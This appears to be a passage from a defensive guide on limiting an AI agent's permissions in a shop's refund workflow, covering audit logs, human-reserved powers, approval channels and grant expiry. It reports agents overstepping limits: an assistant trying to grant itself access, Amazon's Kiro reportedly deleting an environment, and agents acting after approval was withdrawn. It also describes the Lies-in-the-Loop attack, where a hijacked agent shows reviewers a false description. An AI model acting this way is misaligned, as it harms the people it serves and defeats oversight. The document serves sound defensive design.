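The other AEGIS, from Yuan and colleagues, can withdraw access after repeated violations. Repeated alarms are limited evidence of misuse, because with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, an agent making 2 calls a second would cause about 86 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three alarms in a row wouldn't solve this, because all six false alarms in the test had the same cause, and an agent that writes one such query will probably write more. Refusals under the shop's own rule are better evidence, since the rule compares exact table names. But an honest agent may ask twice for a table it needs, so the shop should pause the job rather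 than cancel everything.

Unusual behaviour is even harder to interpret. Surapani and colleagues describe monitoring that learns an agent's normal sequences of calls and flags departures from them, but it would probably also flag an agent investigating a fault that nobody has seen before.

Whichever alert triggers a cut in the agent's access, the enforcement point has to apply it from the next call. If the shop disabled the agent's account but didn't revoke its five-minute database credential, the agent could make another 600 calls before the credential expired. The program that reduces access should log what it withdrew and why, so that a person can decide what to restore.

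### What the log costs

A basic log takes little storage. Shah and Kathrotia's entries averaged 524 bytes, so 1,200 calls would take up about 0.6 megabytes, and an agent making 2 calls a second all year would produce about 33 gigabytes. Full replies need more space, and screenshots need far more. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand steps with screenshots could require gigabytes. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, recording a call took about 48 millionths of a second.

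Personal data is a harder problem, because a complete log brings together information that the permissions kept apart. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes the log a valuable target. One remedy is to keep only hashes in the main log and put the full replies in a separate, encrypted store. But a plain hash doesn't hide short or predictable data. There are only 100,000 possible refund amounts from one cent to $1,000, so a thief could quickly hash them all and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without the secret key.

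To allow personal data to be deleted from a log where no entry may change, Kodathala calculates the chain from the decisions and the hashes of the contents, leaving out the encrypted contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the software erases the contents and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still matches, and the shop can prove that the agent made the call, but nobody can recover what it read. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose destroying the encryption keys instead, and caution that whether this satisfies European privacy law depends on the circumstances. The enforcement point should remove passwords and access tokens before it writes the entry.

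The law may also require a log. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep the records. Surapani and colleagues note that the Act requires traceability without prescribing a design, so hash chaining is optional. An agent that investigates failed refunds probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

Few people need to read the whole log. The manager can see the entries for jobs she set, and an investigator can read the contents of particular entries. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each entry has its own key, so an auditor looking into three events out of a thousand can open only those three. The system should also record each time somebody reads the log. The agent should have no access to the log, because the entries contain data from other jobs and reveal which calls the rules allow. If the shop uses another model to search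 the log, that model will read whatever attackers managed to get into the recorded calls, so it should have no tools except the search.

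## Which powers to reserve for humans and how to keep agents from them

Deleting log entries is one of six powers that the shop should keep for people:

| Reserved power | Why the agent shouldn't have it |
|---|---|
| Granting or extending a scope | The starting permissions would no longer limit the harm the agent can do |
| Editing the rules at the enforcement point | One edit could permit thousands of later calls, all of which would look legitimate |
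| Creating agent identities | The agent could set up a second agent with permissions it lacks itself |
| Deleting logs | Nobody could find out what the agent did or when its scope changed |
| Restoring a suspended agent | A hijacked agent could end its own suspension |
| Approving acts that are severe or hard to undo | Nobody could put the mistake right afterwards |

The shop should also reserve the choice of approvers, since an agent that can appoint an approver can get anything approved.

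An agent that can't create identities can still use sub-agents. People can register a log-reading agent in advance, and the support agent can then assign jobs to that agent and share part of its own scope with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which control what an agent may pass on. An agent may be good at a task without knowing enough to judge whether another agent is competent or trustworthy.

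*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar position on the first power in the table. It says that wider access should require explicit authorisation and that an agent should not inherit it from broad permissions received at deployment.

### A rule for sorting actions

Most actions don't involve the agent's own limits, and the shop has to decide which of them need approval. It should consider how much harm a mistake would do, how likely a mistake is, and whether anyone could undo it. Here is one way to combine the three, with thresholds invented for the shop:

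1. If the action would change the agent's permissions, the rules, the identities, the approvers or the logs, or restore a suspended agent, it belongs in the human tier.
2. If a mistake could cost more than $10,000 or endanger somebody, a person must approve the action. The same applies if a mistake could cost more than $100 and would be hard to undo.
3. For anything else, multiply the cost of a mistake by its probability. If the total for the job is over $50, a person must approve. Otherwise the action can go in the agent tier.

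| Action | Cost of a mistake | Chance of a mistake | Easy to undo? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read last week's 90 refund records | Under $100 | 2% | No | Agent (step 3) |
| Open a ticket asking an engineer to fix the fault | $60 of the engineer's time | 20% | Yes | Agent (step 3) |
| Reissue the 12 refunds | $640 | 5% | No | Human (step 2) |
| Email an apology to the 12 customers | $500 in lost business | 5% | No | Human (step 2) |
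| Add the customers table to the agent's scope | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered | Human (step 1) |
| Delete last week's error logs to free disk space | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered | Human (step 1) |

Reissuing the refunds has an expected cost of only $32, so it would have passed step 3. Probability comes last in the rule because it is the least reliable of the three figures. A 5% error rate in testing is a poor guide to what will happen when a customer plants an instruction designed to cause the error.

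Each ticket is expected to cost $12, so the agent can open four per job before it reaches the limit. Its investigation role is read-only, so it would need a separate, narrow permission to open tickets.

People should fill in the table beforehand, and the enforcement point should apply it, because an agent that rated its own actions could rate a payment as harmless.

### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

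*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives much the same advice. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced its release on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance wrote it: CISA and the National Security Agency from the United States, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

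CISA describes the guidance as a set of recommendations. According to a disclaimer, the material is general and should not be treated as legal advice.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want companies to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. They also want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. If an agent asks to delete logs, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it. The agencies illustrate the danger with an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

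The sentence that bans agents from modifying their own privileges also bans unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A reader could take this to mean that an agent may widen its own scope if the change expires and is recorded. The agencies probably meant the qualification to cover only delegation. The shop should apply the ban on self-modified privileges without exceptions.

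The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. Using agents alone would save people time, but agents built on the same model may all be misled by the same planted text. The shop shouldn't rely on agents alone to approve anything that widens a scope.

The agencies also advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Refund records are arguably sensitive, so a strict reader could object even to the shop's investigation.

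### Making the human tier human in practice

Labelling a permission "humans only" doesn't stop agents from using it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample list of OAuth scopes that reserves the scope for changing an agent's configuration for human administrators, but only in a code comment. The accompanying check looks for the scope in the caller's token, so an agent whose token included it would pass. The restriction works only if the authorisation server never issues a token with that scope to an agent.

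Agents may try to use reserved powers even when nobody has attacked them. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes one case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to grant the access itself.

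The first defence is to keep people's accounts separate from the agent's. An administrator should also have two accounts, one for everyday work and one for the reserved powers, so that an assistant that helps with her email never runs in a session that can change permissions. In Vuppala's design, a separate program makes the changes that people approve, and the agent never has access to that program's credential.

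Approvals also have to arrive through a channel the agent can't operate. If the manager approves requests by pressing a button on a web page, an agent that controls her browser can press it too. Approval by email fails if the agent can send email from her account, and a code sent by text message fails if her messages also appear on her computer. The shop could instead send requests to an app on her phone that the agent can't reach. The enforcement point should generate the text she sees, because an agent writing its own request could describe a payment as a test.

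For higher-risk requests, Vuppala recommends proof that the agent cannot produce, such as a biometric check or a tap to use a passkey. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key, usually kept on a phone or a small security device, that its owner unlocks with a touch, a face scan or a PIN. The shop could use one to approve the refunds as follows:

1. The approval server combines the exact text of the request, including the 12 accounts and amounts, with a new random number, and calculates a hash of the two.
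2. The manager reads the text on her phone and touches the sensor.
3. The phone signs the hash with the secret key.
4. The server checks the signature against a matching public key and accepts it once.

The random number prevents the agent from reusing an old approval. Because the hash covers the text, a signature for $640 won't work for $6,400. An ordinary passkey login isn't tied to any particular request, so the shop's developers would have to add that link.

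Some password managers store passkeys in software, so an agent that controls an unlocked computer might be able to use one. A separate security key that requires a physical touch is safer, but the touch proves only that somebody was there, not that they carefully read what they approved.

### Finding indirect routes to more permission

An agent that can't approve anything may still be able to get more permission indirectly. Suppose the shop lets its agent fix small faults by editing a deployment file, which tells the servers how to run the shop's software. That file also controls which rules the enforcement point loads.

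| The agent controls | It can therefore control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tools | The deployment file | One of the tools edits that file |
| The deployment file | The deployment service | The service carries out whatever the file specifies |
| The deployment service | The enforcement point's rules | The service has the right to replace them |
| The enforcement point's rules | Access to the customers table | The rules determine which tables the agent may read |

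The agent can reach the customers table in four steps, although nobody gave it access. An agent that can edit this deployment file can in effect edit its own policy.

The shop can find such routes by drawing its permissions as a graph. Each account, program, file and permission is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if control of the first gives control of the second. Somebody then follows every path of arrows that starts at the agent. If a path reaches a reserved power, the agent effectively has that power.

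Some steps require two permissions, such as permission to edit a file and permission to start a deployment. Software can handle these steps by keeping a list of everything the agent has obtained and rechecking every step whenever the list grows.

Removing any one arrow would block the route. The best one to remove is probably the deployment service's right to replace the rules, because that also stops every other program that can edit the file from changing the rules this way.

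*TAC* (2023) applies this kind of analysis to cloud systems. The researchers identified five ways of acquiring a permission, including inheriting it and taking over a credential, and wrote 219 templates to describe how permissions flow. They found gaps in the coverage of all existing detectors. They also cite a real attack in which the attacker used a virtual server's permissions to take on a second role that had access to stored data, exposing more than 100 million customer records.

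A graph shows permissions at only one moment. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied how programs' permissions changed over time in one large organisation's section of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and found persistent patterns of escalation that a single snapshot would miss. If the shop's agent received extra access every Monday for a weekly report and lost it that evening, a check on Tuesday would miss it. The shop should redraw the graph whenever permissions change, even temporarily.

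### Why simple permission schemes are easier to check

Some permission schemes are too complicated for any method to analyse reliably. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, rows or columns. For example, if Sam owns a file, a command might let him add "read" to Joe's cell for that file.

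A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no single algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether some sequence of commands would leak a given right.

Their proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each position on the tape becomes a row in the table, owned by the row for the position before it. The symbol at that position becomes a right that the row has over itself, and another right marks the machine's current position and state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks a few rights and changes them. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine this for every machine, so no algorithm can settle every question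 about leaks either.

The answer changes when the commands are more limited:

| Permission scheme | Can an algorithm determine whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands allowed | No |
| No command can create rows or columns | Yes, but probably in time that grows exponentially with the size of the table |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, though it may be slow in the worst case |
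| A specific scheme by Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

The last result also dates from 1976, according to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer security textbook. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper. One was that the proof about commands that make a single change wrongly ignored deletions. They corrected the proof, and its conclusion still holds.

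Harrison and colleagues cautioned that their main result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. They also considered schemes in which each command makes only one change too restricted to be realistic.

They recommend removing trusted people from the table before testing for leaks, because an owner can always give a right away. The shop can remove all its staff from the table and check whether the agent could still gain a permission. If only staff can run the commands that add permissions, it can't, and anyone can confirm this by reading the list of commands. A scheme in which agents lend permissions to one another, or recover them automatically, would take far more analysis.

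### Which people should approve

The person who wants more access shouldn't be the one who grants it. When the manager wants the agent to read another table, a database administrator should decide, because the administrator isn't under the manager's deadline. The shop can let the manager approve the 12 refunds alone, since each is within the $1,000 limit on refunds she could already pay without the agent. It should still bar her from approving a refund to herself.

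A few powers deserve two approvers, including editing the rules, deleting logs and making very large payments. Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of approving a bad request, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The probability that both approve it is:

P(both approve) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers must both approve a request, and each wrongly approves 10% of bad ones, then 1% of bad requests get through when their mistakes are independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, 5.5% get through. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

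*AI Security Priorities* (2026) also argues that approval by several reviewers works when they have different knowledge and their errors are largely unrelated, so organisations will need other safeguards if agents replace the human reviewers. Two people can still make the same mistake if both read only the agent's summary, so the second reviewer should check the request against the payment service's own records.

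### The Kiro outage of December 2025

Amazon introduced compulsory peer review after an AWS outage in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption, according to GeekWire. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

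In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the disruption was brief and the region was in mainland China. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that the agent had deleted the environment.

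The two sides also disagreed about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to delete the environment. For anyone designing permissions, Amazon's concession that the access controls were wrong matters more than the dispute over blame. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems, so it probably wasn't mandatory before. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

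It is unclear whether Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that junior and mid-level engineers now needed this approval, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement.

### Emergency access

Sometimes a fault is urgent and no approver is available. Companies often prepare for this with a "break-glass" account, which has wide powers and is not used in normal times. The shop could keep the security key for this account in a safe. Using the account should immediately alert the owner and every approver, and the access should end after an hour. On the next working day, somebody other than the person who used the account should review what happened.

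The agent should be unable to use this account or declare an emergency. The agent in Vuppala's test tried to grant access after being told that the owner was absent and a deadline was close, and an attacker can easily claim that something is urgent.

The shop will rarely need the account, because many emergencies call for less access. Any member of staff can suspend the agent, and so can software. Finding the cause of a fault mostly requires only read access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the Kiro team uses to investigate alarms. When one went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the engineer on call to decide what to do. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. These are the team's own figures about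 a product it sells, but they suggest that an agent can do most of this work without emergency powers.

The enforcement point may also fail. The person with the emergency key then has to log in to the database directly, and the database's own log will be the only record of what they did, so the shop should make sure the emergency account can't switch that log off.

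## Handling a request for wider access, from refusal to expiry

Emergencies are rare, but the agent will often need something outside its scope. Suppose that by late morning on Monday 5 October, the shop's agent has found the fault, an engineer has fixed it, and the 12 refunds are ready to reissue. The request goes through these states:

| State | What happens | Refunds the agent can have paid |
|---|---|---|
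| Call refused | The agent tries to reissue a refund, and no rule allows it | None |
| Request filed | The agent lists the 12 refunds, and the enforcement point stores the list | None |
| Human review | The manager reads the request on her phone | None |
| Denial or timeout | She refuses, or nobody answers by 13:00 | None |
| Grant | She approves | Those 12, once each |
| Execution | The enforcement point sends the payments | Any of the 12 not yet paid |
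| Expiry | The twelfth payment goes through, or the clock reaches 13:00 | None |
| Return to the former scope | The enforcement point confirms that nothing extra remains | None |

Let P₀ be the agent's permissions before the request and G the 12 payments. Between the grant and its expiry, the agent has at most P₀ ∪ G. Afterwards:

P(after) ⊆ P₀

The two sets may differ because the agent may have given something up in the meantime.

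*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling companies' agents, also treats a timeout as a separate outcome. The company can then end the job or keep it on hold, but the action doesn't go ahead. If silence counted as approval, a hijacked agent could get its requests approved by filing them when nobody was available to review them.

### What the agent should learn from a refusal

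Designers disagree about whether a refusal should give a reason. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving one on 100 tasks that included an attack. Agents safely completed 9 tasks without structured feedback, 37 with it, and 55 when they also used the stated reason to revise their plans. On a separate set of 35 tasks, none of these three setups led to an unsafe action.

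But a detailed refusal also helps an attacker. If it includes the manager's $1,000 limit for approving refunds, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can make it ask for $999.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensible compromise, in which the system allows an action, blocks it, or lists only the missing evidence and approvals. In the paper's example, a traveller has capped a fare at $100, but the price is now $120. The system asks the traveller to raise the limit for that booking and leaves a companion's booking unchanged. It blocks an action outright only for problems that no user can override, such as a broken business rule.

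The shop's refusal might read:

```
REFUSED: issuing refunds is outside your scope.
To ask for approval, use request_approval with the
payment numbers, the amounts, your reason and the
log entries that support it.
Do not try to make the same payment another way.
```

The refusal omits the manager's limit, the other rules and the reviewer's name. If an action, such as refunding more than a customer paid, would be unacceptable even with approval, the refusal should make that clear so that nobody has to review a hopeless request.

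### While the agent waits, and after a denial

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives an identifier for the pending request and an estimated wait. While it waits, the agent can do other work, update the user or plan alternatives, and it gets a notification when somebody decides. The shop's agent, for example, could write up the fault for the manager. An agent shouldn't keep resending the request, and the enforcement point should merge any duplicates.

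The agent also shouldn't receive anything that would help it approve its own request. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway that stores the proposed call and gives the agent only a meaningless identifier. The gateway sends the approval page directly to the user's phone.

A denial should make clear what the agent must not try next. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a language model that reviews coding agents' commands. Its denials name the boundary a command would have crossed, without quoting any secrets, and instruct the agent to find a safer alternative instead of repeating the same operation in another form.

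Giving the agent an approved alternative works better still. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, had coding agents fix a bug and publish the result, then withdrew permission to publish to the live system without telling them. The service refused publication in 12 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 11 of them, the agent published to a separately authorised staging area, which its instructions had named as a fallback. In the other, it stopped. Two smaller models rarely reached the publishing step, so their runs provide little evidence of how agents respond to a refusal.

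The shop's fallback could be to leave the list of refunds for the manager to handle herself. If she denies a request, she should give a reason. If she explains that one customer has already received the money by bank transfer, the agent can file a new request for the other 11. If a new request changes only the wording, the enforcement point should reject it before it reaches her, since repeated requests cause approval fatigue.

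### What a request should contain

Lecture slides on authorisation from UT Austin recommend showing the reviewer the targets, values, timing, exact content and preconditions of an action. A request such as "Approve deployment" is too vague. In their example, an agent asks to publish a make-up quiz. The request identifies the course, the quiz and the student, gives the opening and closing times, includes a hash of the questions, and requires that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

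The shop's request also needs a reason, supporting evidence and a way to undo the action. It might look like this, with every detail invented:

```
Request       RQ-118, for job RF-31
From          refund-investigator, version 12
Working for   staff member 22, support manager
Action        Issue one refund for each payment below
Payments      1187  $48     1203  $35     1219  $72
              1226  $60     1240  $25     1258  $90
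              1263  $44     1271  $51     1290  $38
              1304  $67     1322  $55     1339  $55
Total         12 refunds, $640
Paid to       The card or account each customer paid with
Conditions    The earlier refund still has the status "failed",
              and nobody has refunded that payment since
Evidence      Log entries 4182 to 4197
To undo       No automatic way. The shop would have to ask
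              each customer to return the money.
Expires       5 October 2026, 13:00

Agent's reason (NOT VERIFIED)
  These refunds failed because a security certificate had
  expired. An engineer has now replaced it.
```

The evidence line refers to records the manager can open, so she doesn't have to trust the agent's summary of them. But the agent chose those records and could have left out one that weakens its case. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that evidence produced by an agent can never raise the limit a user has set on its authority. Likewise, in the shop, the agent's evidence can support a request but is never enough to approve it.

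The agent writes only the reason, and it chooses the evidence and the payments. The enforcement point produces everything else from the stored call, the database and text that people wrote beforehand, such as the warning about undoing a refund.

### Why the agent must not write what the reviewer sees

Many coding agents write the description that a user reads before approving a command. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, describes the Lies-in-the-Loop attack, in which a hijacked agent shows the user a harmless description and runs something else, so even a user who reviews the request carefully approves the wrong command.

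Weng's remedy is a separate program that examines the action itself and describes it to the user. The user also sees the agent's description, labelled as untrusted. In 22 test cases with misleading descriptions, a reviewer who relied on the agent's text would have approved every one. Weng's program described the danger in 17 cases and marked the other five as impossible to inspect.

Weng wrote both the program and those cases, so a second test is more informative. That test used 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary software. The program flagged 90.0% of them, but for about two-thirds of the flagged commands it could report only that it couldn't interpret the command. It let the other 10.0% through without a warning, always because the command used software on its list of trusted tools.

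Shortening that list would catch more attacks but interrupt people more often. The program already interrupted them too often, marking 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal commands as impossible to inspect. Weng concludes that a program which only examines commands from outside cannot escape this trade-off. The prototype also depends on the agent being unable to bypass the program or tamper with the approval screen, but it doesn't enforce either condition.

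The shop has an easier job, because its refund tool accepts only a payment number and an amount, which software can display exactly.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the description matters. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. All 15 language models acting as reviewers approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw one generated by the gateway. Across all attacks, the gateway's version raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials.

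No people took part, so these results show that the gateway's description contained the necessary information, but not that a busy manager would notice it. Kodathala and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from putting the approval on a phone instead of in trusted software on the agent's computer. The phone is still safer if the agent might take control of that computer.

### A grant should cover exactly what the reviewer saw

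Once the manager approves, the grant has to allow only the action she read. Otherwise the agent could show her a $48 refund and then pay $480. Weng's program stores a hash of the approved action and refuses any action with a different hash. In a small test, it refused all three substituted actions. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway runs its own stored copy of the call, so nothing the agent sends later can alter the payment.

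Some widely used software for building agents allows an action to be changed after approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined the approval steps in such software and found this was possible in four of the eight cases where they could measure it.

Even an unchanged call can have a different effect. Suppose the manager approves "reissue every refund that failed last week" when there are 12, and a thirteenth appears before the call runs. The shop then makes 13 payments. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. In a test of 1,377 agent-proposed calls, approving the tool, the session or the arguments let through effects broader than the reviewer had agreed to in 7.8% of cases. A program that rehearsed each action, showed the reviewer the result and checked it again before execution let none through. The shop's request avoids the problem by listing payment numbers.

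The manager may want to approve only part of the list. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products offer only yes or no, while others let the reviewer edit the action first. If she removes one refund, the grant should cover the remaining 11. Wang and colleagues' system can handle this because each action in a group keeps its own details, and changing one leaves the others valid.

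### A grant should work only once, even after a crash

Suppose the payment service pays the $48 for payment 1187, but its reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it asks again. If the system issues a new single-use token, the customer receives $96 in total. The manager's one approval has then authorized two payments, even though each token was used only once. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

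Repeat requests seem to be a common risk when the outcome of an action is uncertain. In 10,152 test runs involving high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, agents from three model families asked to repeat an equivalent action 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when a reply got lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

Their system, CapLease, attaches the limit to the approval instead of the token. For each refund, it works like this:

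1. The system makes a permanent record of the action and the manager's confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record, not a new one.
2. Before contacting the payment service, the system marks the approval as in use and creates a unique key for the payment.
3. The service pays and returns a receipt with that key, and the system marks the approval as spent.

If the system crashes after step 2, it tries again with the same key. The payment service recognises the key and returns its earlier answer without paying again. For an approval that allows b uses, the result is:

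payments made ≤ attempts admitted ≤ uses issued ≤ b

Here b is 1 for each of the 12 refunds. Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted the system in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate payments or other actions. However, the first inequality holds only if the payment service recognises repeated keys, and duplicates occurred when the researchers tested a service that didn't.

If the shop's payment service lacks this feature, the shop should follow the stricter rule in *LEANGUARD* (2026). The system treats an approval as used as soon as it records that it is sending the call. If the outcome is unknown, the system doesn't retry automatically, and someone at the shop can check whether the customer received the money.

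The system also has to recognise that "$48" and "$48.00" are the same amount. In a test of equivalent calls with different wording, 13.9% passed as new actions. Xu and colleagues then added rules for each tool, which reduced the figure to 0.9%.

The approval record matters more than the form of the token. A plain server database with the same records and rules prevented duplicates as well as CapLease did. The shop should keep this database where the agent cannot change it, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend for active approvals.

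### The system should check the grant again at the moment of effect

An approval can become invalid before the agent uses it. Suppose the manager approves the refunds at 11:30, but at 11:40 a customer calls to say he has already received his money, so she withdraws her approval for his refund. If the system last checked her approval at 11:35, it may still pay him again at 11:45.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is commit-time authorisation. The service checks the approval and makes the change in one indivisible step, confirming that the approval is still in force, that it covers this exact action and that the facts it depended on are still true. If the check came even a moment earlier, one of these could change before the action happens.

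Such failures have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security notices, all for problems the vendors have since fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent's software did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something it relied on had changed. Thirteen of the 17 concerned one product, so the notices don't show how common such failures are.

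Agents can't be relied on to do the checking. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to make changes only while their approval and its conditions still held, then changed one of these partway through the task. This table shows how often each agent finished the task with an unauthorised change:

| Model | Without a notice of the change | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
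| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a notice, the agents could have used their tools to discover only 14 of the 36 changes, which means that much of the first column reflects missing information rather than disobedience. Notices helped a lot, but the manager can always change her mind after the agent last looks. When the service itself checked, no unauthorised changes went through, as its design guaranteed.

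If the check covers too much, one approved change can invalidate the approval for another. In another test, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket together, and each approval depended on the ticket's current version. The first change created a new version, which invalidated the second approval. The shop would have the same problem if its grant depended on the version of the whole refunds table, because paying the first refund would invalidate the grant for the other 11. Each refund should depend only on the record of its own payment.

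The service must also check that a single approval is both still in force and for the current version of the record. Suppose the manager approves a refund at version 7 of its record. The record changes, she approves the refund again at version 8, and then she withdraws the second approval. If the service checked the two conditions separately, it would wrongly pay the refund, because the version 7 approval is still in force and the version 8 approval matches the current record.

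If one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, they may be unable to check an approval and pay in one step. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact payment, and the payment service uses up the reservation as it pays. The manager can't recall a reservation, so it should last only a short time. In tests on cloud computers, about 96% of reservations for unrelated records completed within a tenth of a second, and nearly all within three-tenths.

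### A grant should end on time, including in sub-agents

At 13:00, every route to a further refund has to close. The agent may have passed a payment to a sub-agent, put one in a queue or scheduled one for midnight. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the obvious ways of stopping it are insufficient:

| What the shop does or sees | What could still cause a payment |
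|---|---|
| A service confirms a request to cancel | Work that the service had already started or passed on |
| The agent's program exits | A queued message or scheduled job |
| The shop revokes the agent's token | Another token derived from it, or a payment already accepted |

The method first marks the original approval as ended, so nobody can create new permissions from it. Every service that could still act on the approval then blocks further actions that depend on it. Finally, the system accounts for anything in transit between services. If information is missing, it reports the result as undetermined and never assumes success just because enough time has passed. Work that has its own approval continues, so a log-reading sub-agent shared with another job can carry on.

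In a small set of simulated runs, cancelling the task or ending the original approval didn't stop a scheduled action, but also blocking it at the receiving service did. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their method can't confirm that authority has ended at an outside service that doesn't report its pending work.

The shop has a simpler option because all its refunds go through one payment service. It can give sub-agents and queued jobs only the request number, RQ-118, and have the payment service look up the approval before each refund. Ending the approval then removes the permission from every sub-agent and job.

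Expiry can't undo a refund or erase what the agent has read. If the manager had approved access to a fourth table, rows from that table could remain in the agent's conversation or saved memory after the permission ended. The shop should close the session and delete saved copies before treating the agent as back within its former scope. If the same request recurs every week, the agent's permanent scope may need review.

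### One action, one time window or one class of actions

The manager could avoid repeated requests by approving more at once. The table compares her options if 12 refunds fail every week for four weeks. It assumes the agent can make 2 calls a second, the shop has about 218,000 past payments, and the payment service blocks a second refund of the same payment.

| Form of grant | What she approves | Decisions in four weeks | Most that one grant could cost |
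|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A single refund from the list | 48 | $90 |
| One exact batch | The 12 listed refunds | 4 | $640 |
| One time window | Any refund of up to $100, for ten minutes | 4 | $120,000 |
| One class of actions | Any refund of up to $100, until she withdraws permission | 1 | About $21.8 million |
| One class with limits | Failed refunds of up to $100, at most 12 a week for four weeks | 1 | $4,800 |

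At the agent's speed, ten minutes is long enough for 1,200 refunds. Approving the exact batch takes no more decisions than approving a time window, and could cost less than 1% as much. She still has to read 12 lines, but approving the batch is the best choice for this job.

Approving a limited class of payments might make sense if the fault kept returning. Compared with approving four exact batches of $640, or $2,560 in total, it would save three decisions but could cost up to $2,240 more. The bigger drawback is that nobody would review the individual payments and catch one prompted by planted text.

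Software has to enforce every limit in such a grant. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, each detail of a later action must match what the user approved, unless the grant explicitly lets that detail vary within a limit. The grant also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. In their tests, the design blocked every attempt to use a grant for something else, whereas every attempt succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to a specific action.

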